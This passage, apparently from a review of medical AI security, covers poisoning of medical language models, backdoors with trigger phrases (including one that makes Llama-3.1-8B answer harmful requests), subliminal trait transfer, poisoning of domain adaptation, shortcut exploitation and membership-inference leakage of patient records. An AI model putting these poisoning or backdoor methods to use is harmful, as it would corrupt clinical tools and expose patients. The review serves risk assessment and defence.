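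*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated attack on the Pile, a popular public collection of training text. The researchers replaced 0.001% of the training tokens (words and fragments of words) with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to repeat medical errors than those trained on the original. In a collection of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% would be a million tokens, or a thousand articles of a thousand tokens each.

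The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports the increase in harmful answers as 4.8% but does not make clear whether this is relative or in percentage points. If a clean model gave harmful answers to 20% of the test questions, the poisoned one would give them to about 21% if the increase is relative, or 24.8% if it is in percentage points. Either way, the poisoning moderately increased how often the model was wrong, whereas a good backdoor gives the attacker control over every answer when the trigger is present.

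The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on the public benchmarks that developers use to evaluate medical language models. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) reported a similar result after planting false facts directly in a model's weights. One likely reason is that a benchmark averages over many topics. If 20 of 1,000 exam questions concern the misinformation and the model gets five more of them wrong, the score drops by half a percentage point, which is easy to miss.

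NYU Langone, the health system where the team works, describes how an attacker could hide false articles in a web page so that visitors don't see them but automated collection still picks them up. Its example is an invented study claiming that surgeons can safely open the skull without anaesthesia. A data supplier who checks web pages by eye could miss such text, so any check has to cover the text that the collection software stores.

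Alber and colleagues compared poisoned models with clean counterparts, so the extra errors can be traced to the training text, and starting from a different pre-trained model would reduce them. These errors would be an inherited vulnerability if they persisted after fine-tuning, but a hospital that fine-tunes on accurate clinical text might correct some of them.

### Screening answers against a knowledge graph

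Alber and colleagues also proposed a way to catch harmful answers after a model produces them. Their screen compares the model's output with a biomedical knowledge graph, which stores medical facts as links between items, such as a drug and the disease it treats. This check doesn't require knowing how the model learned a false claim. According to NYU Langone, the screen works in nearly real time, on ordinary consumer hardware and with any language model.

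The screen caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines recall R, the share of harmful content that the screen catches, with precision P, the share of flagged content that really is harmful:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A recall of 0.919 and an F1 score of 0.857 imply a precision of about 0.80. About 8% of the harmful content went undetected, and about one flag in five was a false alarm.

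False alarms would probably make up a larger share of all alarms in a hospital, because precision depends on how common harmful content is. Suppose a screen catches 92% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If 10 of 1,000 answers are harmful, it will flag about 9 harmful answers and 99 safe ones. Clinicians who see that many false alarms may start to ignore all alarms.

The screen also depends on the graph, which may not yet have a link that matches a true statement about a new drug, or may contain a false link that lets misinformation through. Developers often build these graphs from published literature. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a malicious actor could use a language model to corrupt that knowledge in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*. A hospital would gain more from the screen if the graph came from sources outside its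 model's training text.

### The number of poisoned documents and their share

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the backdoors they tested required a near-constant number of poisoned samples, whatever the size of the training set. Larger training sets would offer some protection if success depended on the share of poisoned text, because the attacker would have to supply more of it as the set grew.

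Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models were trained on more text, at about 20 tokens per weight in the standard setting. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured the attack's success by the increase in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase above 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

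The increase exceeded 200 for every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The table compares 250 documents with the 0.001% in the medical experiment, using the average poisoned document length of 1,680 tokens.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
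| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 238 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,548 |

For the smallest model, 0.001% would be fewer documents than the 100 that failed, but for the largest it would be about six times as many as the attacker needed. A percentage is therefore a poor measure of an attacker's effort without the size of the training set.

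Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In another test, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. A hospital that fine-tunes on a borrowed set of instructions can't assume that adding its own clean examples will weaken a backdoor.

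It is less clear whether a constant number of poisoned documents would be enough to spread medical misinformation. A rare trigger phrase hardly ever appears in clean text, so adding clean text doesn't teach the model anything that contradicts the backdoor. A false claim about a vaccine competes with every accurate statement about that vaccine, and a larger collection contains more accurate statements. The share of poisoned documents may therefore matter more for misinformation than for backdoors, at least on well-covered subjects. A rare disease with few accurate pages about it would be an easier target.

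Before a hospital would use a language model, developers normally train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pre-training backdoors would survive this training. When they continued pre-training on clean text, attack success declined slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They describe earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive later training as inconclusive. One study found that a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish persisted through later training. Another found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, but it had not planted them during pre-training.

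Supplying a few hundred documents seems feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. This would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pre-training collection, which is 270 times the share in the medical experiment. Image collections are open to similar tampering. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), though not a medical study, showed that attacks work on uncurated data in contrastive learning. CLIP used this method to learn to give matching images and text similar features.

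### Estimates for healthcare AI as a whole

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, extend the argument about absolute numbers to medicine. They conclude that 100–500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare AI system whatever the size of its training set. The attack success rate, which they define as the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the malicious behaviour, is typically at least 60%. Their estimates cover language models, image networks, scheduling software that learns from rewards, and models that several hospitals train together.

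Abtahi and colleagues analyzed 41 published studies from 2019 to 2025 and used them to construct eight hypothetical scenarios, but they ran no new attacks and generated no new data. Their figures can't be more reliable for medicine than the underlying experiments, which their summary table describes mainly as laboratory benchmarks and simulations. A hospital therefore can't use the range of 100–500 to work out how many altered scans would compromise its own classifier.

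Some of the figures are also hard to trace. For vision transformers, the table gives 200–400 poisoned samples and a success rate of 65–85%, citing a 2018 paper that predates the architecture. For language models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights, it cites a study of instruction tuning by Wan and colleagues, although that range of sizes matches the experiments by Souly and colleagues. It also cites the Wan study for models that several institutions train jointly. An appendix lists further references that may support the figures, but the sources cited beside them don't establish the claim for each type of model.

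In the scenario closest to transfer learning, an attacker plants a backdoor by inserting 1,000–2,000 poisoned samples while a company pre-trains a medical foundation model. Abtahi and colleagues assume that the backdoor survives fine-tuning, so all of the 50 to 200 institutions that adapt the model inherit it. The experiments on faces, skin images and speech showed that only some backdoors survive, so the number of affected institutions is a worst case that assumes a backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning.

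By one estimate, hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to discover poisoning, and longer if the data came from many institutions. The estimate rests on expert judgement, since none of the attack scenarios analysed is a documented incident. The analysis is more useful for showing who could insert data. Technicians, laboratory staff and research coordinators all add records as part of their normal work, so a poisoning attack may not require breaking into a system. Building a model in-house would not remove the risk, because hospital staff could still alter the training data and the hospital would probably start from someone else's foundation model.

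### How domain adaptation can match the wrong classes

A hospital may have thousands of unlabelled images from its own scanner and a labelled collection from another institution. Unsupervised domain adaptation lets it train a model on both. The method trains an encoder and a head to classify the borrowed images correctly, while making the features of the two sets hard to tell apart. If the encoder produces similar features for pneumonia in both sets, a head trained on the borrowed labels should also work on the hospital's images.

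One common method, DANN, includes a second network that learns to use an image's features to predict which set the image came from. The encoder learns to make that prediction fail, which pushes the features of the two sets to match. But the features can match overall even when the classes do not. The encoder could place the hospital's healthy lungs where the borrowed pneumonia cases are, and its pneumonia cases where the borrowed healthy lungs are.

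Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, prove a limit on what such methods can guarantee. In the terms of this field, the borrowed images are the source domain S and the hospital's images are the target domain T. In simplified notation, their result is

e_T ≥ M − e_S − D,

where e_T and e_S are the error rates on the two sets, and D measures how much their features differ. M measures how far the correct labels for the two sets disagree when images have the same features. An earlier result gives a matching upper limit, which reduces to e_T ≤ e_S + D when M is zero.

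Suppose training leaves e_S at 0.02 and D at 0.03. If the classes match, M is 0 and the error on the hospital's images is at most 5%. If the encoder has matched most of the classes wrongly and M is 0.9, the error is at least 85%. The developer can estimate e_S and D, but will get the same reassuring values in both cases. Estimating M would require labels for the hospital's images, and the developer has none.

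Mehra and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could cause the classes to be matched incorrectly. In one test, the borrowed data were photographs of house numbers and the target data were handwritten digits. The attacker added mislabelled images to the borrowed set, using either more house numbers or handwritten digits like those in the target set. The number of added images was 10% of the number of target images. The table shows accuracy on the target digits for four adaptation methods. Without adaptation, a network trained on the house numbers scored 72.4%.

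| Method | Clean borrowed data | Mislabelled house numbers added | Mislabelled handwritten digits added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 78.1% | 70.3% | 1.5% |
| CDAN | 79.2% | 73.7% | 12.3% |
| MCD | 96.2% | 85.9% | 1.0% |
| SSL | 66.9% | 62.0% | 0.3% |

Mislabelled house numbers did limited damage because there were also many correctly labelled ones. The mislabelled handwritten digits were the only labelled examples that looked like the target images, so they determined how the networks classified those images. The false labels followed a consistent rule and the networks learned it, so accuracy with every method except CDAN fell below the 10% expected from guessing.

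The damage was smaller in tests on photographs of office objects, where the networks started from ImageNet weights. With Amazon product pictures as the borrowed data, DANN's accuracy on digital-camera photographs fell from 84.1% to 59.8%. Mehra and colleagues attribute the smaller damage to the pre-trained features, which change slowly during adaptation. The images and classes also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pre-training.

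When the roles were reversed and the Amazon pictures became the target, even mislabelled camera photographs lowered DANN's accuracy from 64.7% to 44.3%. The Amazon set was about five times as large as the camera set, so poison equal to 10% of the target was about half the size of the clean borrowed data. A hospital with a large image archive and a small borrowed collection could be similarly vulnerable if the attacker can add that much poison.

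Inspecting the borrowed images may not reveal the problem. In another version of the attack, the mislabelled images were house numbers with a faint handwritten digit blended in. At the strongest setting tested for this pair, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 33.3% with DANN and from 96.2% to 17.0% with MCD. Checking labels is not always enough either. In a simple two-class test, Mehra and colleagues used subtly altered images with correct labels to make the model misclassify one chosen target image.

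None of these experiments used medical data, and no medical version appears to exist. The most damaging attack on a hospital would require images resembling those from its own scanner. An outsider might not have such images, but a partner institution with the same equipment would. The hospital could detect a general failure by labelling a few of its images. At the accuracies in the table, DANN would classify about 16 of 20 test images correctly after clean training, and probably none or one after poisoning with handwritten digits. Such a small test would not detect an attack on a single patient's image.

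Synthetic data from another model is also borrowed data, and removing suspicious content may not make it safe. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of cats, and had it produce unrelated material such as number sequences. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes how a student model fine-tuned on this material could acquire the trait, most consistently when both models came from the same base model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports no transfer between models with different origins. The usual explanation is that when two models start from nearly the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves it towards the teacher's other behaviour. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) examines this explanation over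 many training steps. Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in seven new tasks, whereas *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to low-rank adapters. There appears to be no published test of the effect in medicine. A hospital that replaces patient notes with synthetic ones to protect privacy could in principle import a teacher's bias, and *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering by content may not prevent this.

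### Shortcuts and the choice of source dataset

A shortcut is a feature that helps a model predict the label in its training data but has no medical connection with the disease, such as the chest drain in the earlier example of collapsed lungs. Shortcuts arise without an attacker, and the source model can affect how readily the adapted model learns them.

Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Source Matters*, compared networks pre-trained on ImageNet with networks pre-trained on RadImageNet, a collection of medical images that includes CT, MRI and ultrasound but no X-rays. They fine-tuned both kinds to find lung masses on chest X-rays and CT scans, and atelectasis on chest X-rays. Each training set had only 248 to 500 images, including those used for validation.

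The experimenters themselves planted the shortcuts in the clinical data. They altered images with a small tag, or with smoothing or noise too slight to see, and did so more often when the patient had the disease. For atelectasis, they selected the images so that more of the patients with the condition were women.

They then tested each network in two ways. In the ordinary test, the shortcut appeared as it had during training. In the reversed test, they put it on every image without the disease, so a network that relied on it would rank healthy patients as sick.

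The ImageNet and RadImageNet networks had similar AUCs in the ordinary test, and both scored higher as the shortcut became more closely tied to the disease. In the reversed test, the ImageNet networks did worse. On CT scans with the tag, AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.02 for the ImageNet networks and to 0.22 for the RadImageNet networks. With smoothing, it fell from 0.70 to 0.01 for ImageNet and from 0.83 to 0.60 for RadImageNet.

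RadImageNet's advantage varied. When the patient's sex was the shortcut, the gap in AUC averaged 0.12, smaller than for the tag or smoothing on X-rays but still statistically significant. With noise on X-rays, both kinds of network relied heavily on the shortcut. Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that RadImageNet gave no protection there because it contains no X-rays, so medical pre-training may help less when it uses a different type of scan.

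One proposed explanation is that networks learn from ImageNet to detect letters, which help to identify objects such as computer keyboards, and that this makes a tag easier to learn as a shortcut. But networks trained from random weights did about as badly on CT scans as the ImageNet networks. If ImageNet had created the weakness, the networks trained from random weights should have done better. The results fit better with the idea that RadImageNet protects against some shortcuts and ImageNet does not.

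The random networks seemed resistant on X-rays only because they had failed to learn the task. Just 30% of those images showed a mass, and the networks tended to label every image as normal.

As with the chest drain, only an ImageNet network's extra reliance compared with a RadImageNet network's could count as inherited, such as the 0.20 difference in AUC with the tag. Even that is doubtful, because the random networks did no better, which makes the extra reliance hard to trace to anything ImageNet contributed. The difference still matters to a hospital choosing a source model, whatever its cause.

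The medical content of RadImageNet may not be the only cause. *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging* (2023) notes that the two collections also differ in colour, number of classes and diversity, since RadImageNet comes from a limited number of patients. In the shortcut experiments, RadImageNet networks also trained for an average of 141 passes through the data, compared with 72 for the other networks. The results were similar across four convolutional networks, but Juodelyte and colleagues did not test vision transformers, which many newer medical foundation models use.

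### From an accidental shortcut to an attack

A shortcut becomes a security problem when someone uses it deliberately. Suppose a hospital usually X-rays its sickest patients in bed, using a portable machine that stamps a tag on each image. A classifier trained on the hospital's images may treat the tag as a sign of disease. A clinician who wants an insurer's software to approve an unnecessary procedure could then add the tag to a healthy patient's image. Someone who wants to hide a disease could remove the tag.

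The reversed test gives some idea of what this could do, since the networks ranked healthy patients' images as diseased when the shortcut was added to them, but it did not simulate an attack. Juodelyte and colleagues report AUC, which depends on how images rank against each other. They do not report how often the shortcut would push an image over the threshold for a diagnosis. They also made the association between shortcut and disease as strong as possible in the most extreme cases, while a real hospital's data would usually contain many exceptions.

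Exploiting a shortcut takes less technical skill than making an adversarial example. The attacker doesn't have to compute a perturbation or obtain the model's weights, but must still discover what the model relies on, and public training data could provide clues. A tag would look normal to a radiologist, and slight smoothing would be invisible. Patient sex is harder to exploit because it affects the anatomy throughout the image, but a model that relies on it may still misdiagnose patients without any attacker.

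An attacker who supplies training data could also create a shortcut on purpose. For example, a partner institution could send genuine, correctly labeled scans with a tag on most of the diseased cases. The tags would affect the model just as they would if they had come from a busy ward's portable machine, so the hospital could find the shortcut but be unable to tell whether it was deliberate.

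## Patient data exposed by reused models

Reusing a model can also expose the patient records used to train or fine-tune it. If a hospital shares a model trained on its records and other institutions build on that model, someone with access to one of their systems may learn about the first hospital's patients. This can happen without tampering, because ordinary training leaves traces of individual records in a model's weights. An attacker can also alter a source model so that it leaks more about the records a hospital later uses to fine-tune it.

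### How membership inference works

Most studies measure exposure through membership inference, an attack that reveals only whether a person's record was in the training data. This may be harmless for a model trained on a broad mix of patients. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) points out that membership can be sensitive if everyone in the training set had the same condition, such as cancer.

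The attack works because models are often slightly more confident about records they have trained on. A high confidence score alone is weak evidence that the model trained on an X-ray, since any competent model will be confident about an easy one. The attacker therefore needs to know how confident models tend to be about the same X-ray with and without training on it, and can estimate this using reference models that they train or borrow.

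Attackers usually convert the confidence p to z = ln(p / (1 − p)), because z roughly follows a bell curve. In this invented example, models that did not train on a patient's X-ray give an average z of 1 (a confidence of 0.73), and models that did give an average of 3 (0.95). Both bell curves have a standard deviation of 1. The hospital's model gives a confidence of 0.92, so z is 2.5. The likelihood ratio compares how well the two explanations fit this score:

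Λ = exp(−(2.5 − 3)² / 2) / exp(−(2.5 − 1)² / 2) = e^(−0.125) / e^(−1.125) ≈ 2.7.

The score is 2.7 times as likely for an X-ray that was in the training data as for one that was not. If the attacker put the probability of membership at 50% before seeing the score, the score raises it to 73%. If only one in 100 candidates was in the training data, the score raises the probability from 1% to less than 3%.

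The same averages show how exposed a record is. The AUC of the attack is the probability that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that was not:

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of z for models trained with and without the record. For this patient it is Φ(1.41) = 0.92. For a patient whose averages were 1.1 and 1, it would be 0.53, barely better than guessing. If one patient in 100 resembled the first and the rest resembled the second, the average would also be about 0.53, and a hospital that looked only at the average would miss the exposed patient.

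### Risk to individual patients in seven datasets

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, found this pattern in real clinical data. They used seven datasets.

| Dataset | Records used | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 14 chest conditions |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 14 chest conditions |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin images | Benign, malignant or not a growth |
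| FairVision | 28,542 retinal images | Seven classes of eye health |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | Breast density |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 ECGs | Groups of heart conditions |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency department records | Admission to hospital |

For each dataset, the experimenters trained 200 models on random halves of the patients and calculated the AUC for every record. Each patient's score was the highest AUC among their records, because identifying one record is enough to show that the patient was included. Average attack success was close to guessing, but every dataset contained a small group of highly vulnerable patients. Careless training is an unlikely explanation, because the experimenters had taken steps to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that don't help with new cases.

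Unusual records are more likely to be exposed. A model can learn what a healthy lung looks like from thousands of patients, but it may have to learn a rare appearance from one or two. Knolle and colleagues compared the most vulnerable 1% of records with each whole dataset and found that small groups were often overrepresented. In the emergency records, patients insured by Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes, appeared in that 1% more than twice as often as expected. Black patients appeared 31% more often than expected and cancer patients 18% more often.

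The differences were larger for mammograms. Mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer were about 13 times as common among the most vulnerable records as in the whole dataset, although the models predicted only breast density and never received tumour labels. Group size explains only part of the excess risk, since the correlation between the two was weak to moderate.

Larger models exposed more people. On the skin images, no patient had an AUC of 0.95 or higher with a small convolutional network of about 1.5 million weights. With a larger convolutional network, the share was about 1 in 10,000, which is only one or two images in a dataset of this size. It rose to 1 in 1,000 with a vision transformer. The largest increase, to 1 in 10, came when the same transformer received images of 128 by 128 pixels instead of 64 by 64. On CheXpert, the transformers also exposed more patients than the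 convolutional networks did, but they diagnosed less accurately.

The transformer in the skin test was pre-trained on more than 14 million everyday photographs and then fine-tuned on skin images. The attack targeted the skin images, so it showed leakage of the clinical training data but did not test for leakage of the photographs. The test did not include the same transformer trained from random weights, so it can't show whether pre-training made the skin images easier to identify.

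### What the attacker must already have

The attacker needs the patient's record, its correct label, and the model's confidence scores from a single query on that record. The attacker also needs reference models, which can be trained on similar data or borrowed. Someone who already holds a patient's X-ray may know a good deal about the patient, and would learn from the attack only whether the X-ray was in the model's training data.

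An attacker sometimes needs only part of a patient's record. Knolle and colleagues reduced the emergency records to 20 items, covering age, sex, main complaints and vital signs such as temperature and heart rate. In another test, they kept only one of the 12 channels of an ECG. Attacks generally became less successful, but some patients remained highly vulnerable. An employer or relative might know enough about a patient to try the attack on an emergency record.

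Knolle and colleagues also attacked two published chest X-ray models, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR, using a single borrowed reference model, with AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. For each model, the training images came from one hospital's dataset and the images not used in training came from the other's, so the attack may have partly detected which hospital an image came from. Knolle and colleagues argue that a real attacker would face such differences too. But these differences would not help an attacker tell which patients from the same hospital were included in the training data.

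The near-perfect results for individuals came from about 100 models trained with each record and 100 without it. An attacker with one or two reference models would estimate both bell curves less precisely and would probably do worse.

Memorisation may also harm patients even if no one attacks the model. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that training on a patient's past records shifted a model's predictions for the same patient's later records, even when the patient's health had changed. The model may be recognising the person rather than the disease, which could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

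### Clinical notes and health-record models

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) had already asked, in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, whether a hospital could safely publish a BERT model trained on notes that still identified patients. They tried to recover personal health information from a BERT model trained on MIMIC-III notes, but simple methods found nothing meaningful. That result is reassuring only for those methods and that model, and later work has found more leakage.

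Removing names does not prevent membership inference. In *De-identification is not enough*, an attack had an AUC of 0.79 against a model that was trained on de-identified notes to assign diagnosis codes. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) found limited but measurable leakage from Llemr, a model that answers clinical questions.

Generative models can also reproduce their training text. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 50 tokens of a training document and checked whether the output repeated at least 30 consecutive tokens of the rest. Me-LLaMA, which had been trained on clinical notes, did so for 15.3% of MIMIC-III samples, compared with 0.1% for Llama 2, the general model it was built from. Some of the repeated text may be standard wording that appears in many notes.

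In another test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records that they had deliberately not de-identified. The model then reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Memorisation rose well before diagnostic accuracy peaked, so stopping training at the most accurate point would not have prevented it. If the hospital shared such a model for others to build on, they would be starting from a model that contained these patients' details.

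Newer foundation models learn from structured health records, which are sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results. Memorisation is harder to recognise in these models, because a model may correctly infer that a patient has diabetes from their use of insulin, without having memorised the record. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) designed six tests to distinguish memorisation from such inference and applied them to EHRMamba2, a model trained on the public MIMIC-IV records.

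Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged a case when the model predicted a sensitive diagnosis in more than 30% of its continuations. No case met this threshold when the model was given only a patient's age. When it was given 50 codes from the record, they flagged 202 patients with mental-health diagnoses as the target, and 72% of those predictions were correct. Many were probably sound medical inferences. In one infectious-disease case, the model predicted HIV after a very low count of a type of immune cell. It is harder to explain why the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations for a 48-year-old whose record showed little except falls and a short emergency visit. They also flagged two cases among patients with rare codes.

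A membership inference test on 10,000 samples showed no statistically significant difference between patients inside and outside the training set. The test measured the group as a whole, and Knolle and colleagues' results show that a group measure can miss a few exposed patients.

In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) ruled out medical inference more cleanly. They added a random letter, A or B, to the end of each of 228,508 patients' records and trained a model on the result. Nothing in a patient's history predicts the letter, so a model can recover it only by memorising the patient's record. The AUC was 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.500 for others. A model deliberately overfitted to 1,000 patients scored 1.000, which confirms that the test detects strong memorisation.

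Stibbe and colleagues tested whether a model trained without the letters leaked diagnoses of depression. They gave the model just enough of each patient's record to distinguish it from every other record. At the best checkpoint, depression appeared in 16.4% of continuations for training patients who had the diagnosis and 16.8% for comparable patients outside the training set. The model therefore revealed no more about the patients it had trained on than about the others. But the prompts were short, and depression often appeared too late in a record for the generated text to reach it.

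### Whether the leakage survives fine-tuning

Neither Tonekaboni and colleagues nor Stibbe and colleagues fine-tuned the original health-record model for a new clinical task and repeated the attacks, so their results can't show whether an adapted model inherits the leakage. Tonekaboni and colleagues came closest when they trained a classifier on the model's frozen features, much as a hospital would train a head. The classifier failed to recover sensitive diagnoses, but they did not use it to test for membership in the training data.

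Li and colleagues did test persistence, using Meditron-7B, a medical language model, before and after fine-tuning on medical questions. On clinical guidelines, the share of outputs with at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text fell only from 8.85% to 7.90%. (One sentence in the paper reverses these figures, but its results table gives 8.85% for the original model.)

Up to 87% of memorised content reportedly remained after fine-tuning. This figure is the amount of text that both the original and fine-tuned models reproduced, divided by the amount that either reproduced. In the same data, 93% of what the original model had memorised remained with the longest prompts and 79% with the shortest. For abstracts of medical papers, this share was between 59% and 78%. All this text was public, so the experiment shows that memorised passages can survive fine-tuning, but not that patient records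 do.

The clearest evidence of inherited leakage comes from outside medicine, in *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (Abascal, Wu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers pretrained image networks with and without particular photographs, fine-tuned them for other tasks, and tried to identify which photographs had been used in pretraining by querying only the fine-tuned networks. The compared networks differ in little besides their pretraining, as the definition of an inherited vulnerability requires.

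The table shows the share of pre-training images that the attack identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of other images as pre-training images. Random guessing would identify 1%. The pre-training images came from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

| Pre-training | New task | Weights retrained | Identified from adapted model | Identified from source model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Broader versions of the same classes | Head only | 16.1% | 22.9% |
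| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Head only | 8.0% | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 90% | 4.7% | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Pet breeds | All | 2.6% | 22.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Everyday objects | Head only | 41.5% | 60.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Everyday objects | 96% | 20.6% | 60.1% |

The attack works even when the new task doesn't include the label used in pre-training. For example, pre-training on one photograph of a dugong, a marine mammal, made fine-tuned networks more likely to classify that photograph as an elephant or a platypus. The attacker looks for such shifts across all the new labels.

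Retraining more weights reduced leakage, and little remained when the new task was unlike the old one. This suggests that a hospital that trains only a head on a shared pathology encoder would put the patients in the encoder's training data at more risk of exposure than one that retrains the whole network for a different purpose. The attack used 128 reference networks, each pre-trained and then fine-tuned, and the attacker had to know the target's architecture and training procedure. Few attackers could repeat this for a large foundation model. A version that needed less computation, tested on a public language model fine-tuned to sort text by topic, had AUCs of 0.67 and 0.59 on two tasks.

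In published work, no one appears to have pre-trained a model on patient records, fine-tuned it for another clinical task and then tried to identify the original patients.

### Source models altered to leak

*Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) showed that an attacker can alter a pre-trained model so that fine-tuning stores some of the new training examples in its weights. An attacker who later obtains the fine-tuned weights can reconstruct dozens of these examples. The attack worked on a vision transformer and BERT, and Feng and Tramèr describe its effect on the models' usefulness as minimal.

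Attackers who could only query the fine-tuned model could still determine with 100% accuracy whether a record was in its training data. For simple models, they could also recover whole training inputs. In a separate paper also called *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), Wen and colleagues aimed only to make membership inference more precise, and reported that their attack worked on image encoders and two kinds of language model.

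This leakage is inherited because it comes from the altered weights and would be smaller with a clean source model. A hospital that trains on its own computers can still expose patient records if it publishes the finished model or lets outsiders query it, contrary to the usual assumption that local training keeps records safe. Feng and Tramèr tested only full fine-tuning and left adapters to future work. Their main examples were not medical, so it is unknown how many patient records a medical model built this way would capture.

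### Differential privacy at each training stage

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for every two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record, and every set E of possible models,

Pr[M(X) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ E] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Developers usually achieve this protection by capping each example's effect on every training step and adding random noise.

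The definition also limits membership inference. If an attack wrongly labels a share F of people outside the training set as members, it can correctly identify at most e^ε · F + δ of those inside. With F at 1% and ε at 0.5, the limit is about 1.65%. With ε at 9, e^ε is about 8,100, so an attack could identify everyone in the training set without exceeding the limit.

The guarantee covers only the data in the stage that used it.

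| Stage with differential privacy | Source model's original records | Hospital's fine-tuning records |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | Protected | Not protected |
| Fine-tuning only | Not protected | Protected |
| Both | Protected | Protected |

Differentially private fine-tuning does not protect the patients whose records trained the source model, because its guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. When Abascal and colleagues fine-tuned a head with ε at 0.5, a membership-inference attack still identified 10.7% of the pre-training images at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 16.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. If the guarantee had covered those images, the attack could have identified at most 1.65% of them at that rate.

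People whose records appear in both the pre-training data and the private fine-tuning data also lose protection. In a further test, the attack identified 8.5% of the images that were in both datasets. A patient treated at two hospitals could have records in both without either hospital knowing.

Differentially private fine-tuning limits what an attacker can extract through a tampered source model, but only if ε is small. Developers often accept a large ε because ordinary attacks achieve much less than the theoretical maximum. Feng and Tramèr's altered models leaked nearly that maximum, so a hospital that doesn't trust its source model can't assume that attacks will fall well short of it.

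The standard definition of differential privacy protects single records, but many patients contribute several. If a patient has five records and ε is 1 for each, ε for the patient as a whole rises to about 5, which is a weaker guarantee. Knolle and colleagues found that stronger protection reduced the risk for all patients, but at ε = 1 some patients' risk still exceeded the limit for a single record. They recommend applying the guarantee to all of a patient's records together.

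How much this protection reduces accuracy in medicine is less certain. Knolle and colleagues compared attack success with diagnostic performance for private ECG and mammogram models. They tuned these models only at ε = 100, a very weak privacy setting, and say that tuning them separately at each privacy level would probably have improved performance. Their results may therefore overstate the accuracy lost to strong protection. Citing other research, they argue that strong privacy guarantees can come with minimal loss of accuracy.

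They also say some trade-off is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases. A model may need to learn a rare disease from a few unusual records, and differential privacy limits what it can learn from each one. Average accuracy could hide the resulting loss of accuracy on rare diseases, just as average attack success hides the exposed patients, so a hospital would need to check accuracy for small groups separately.

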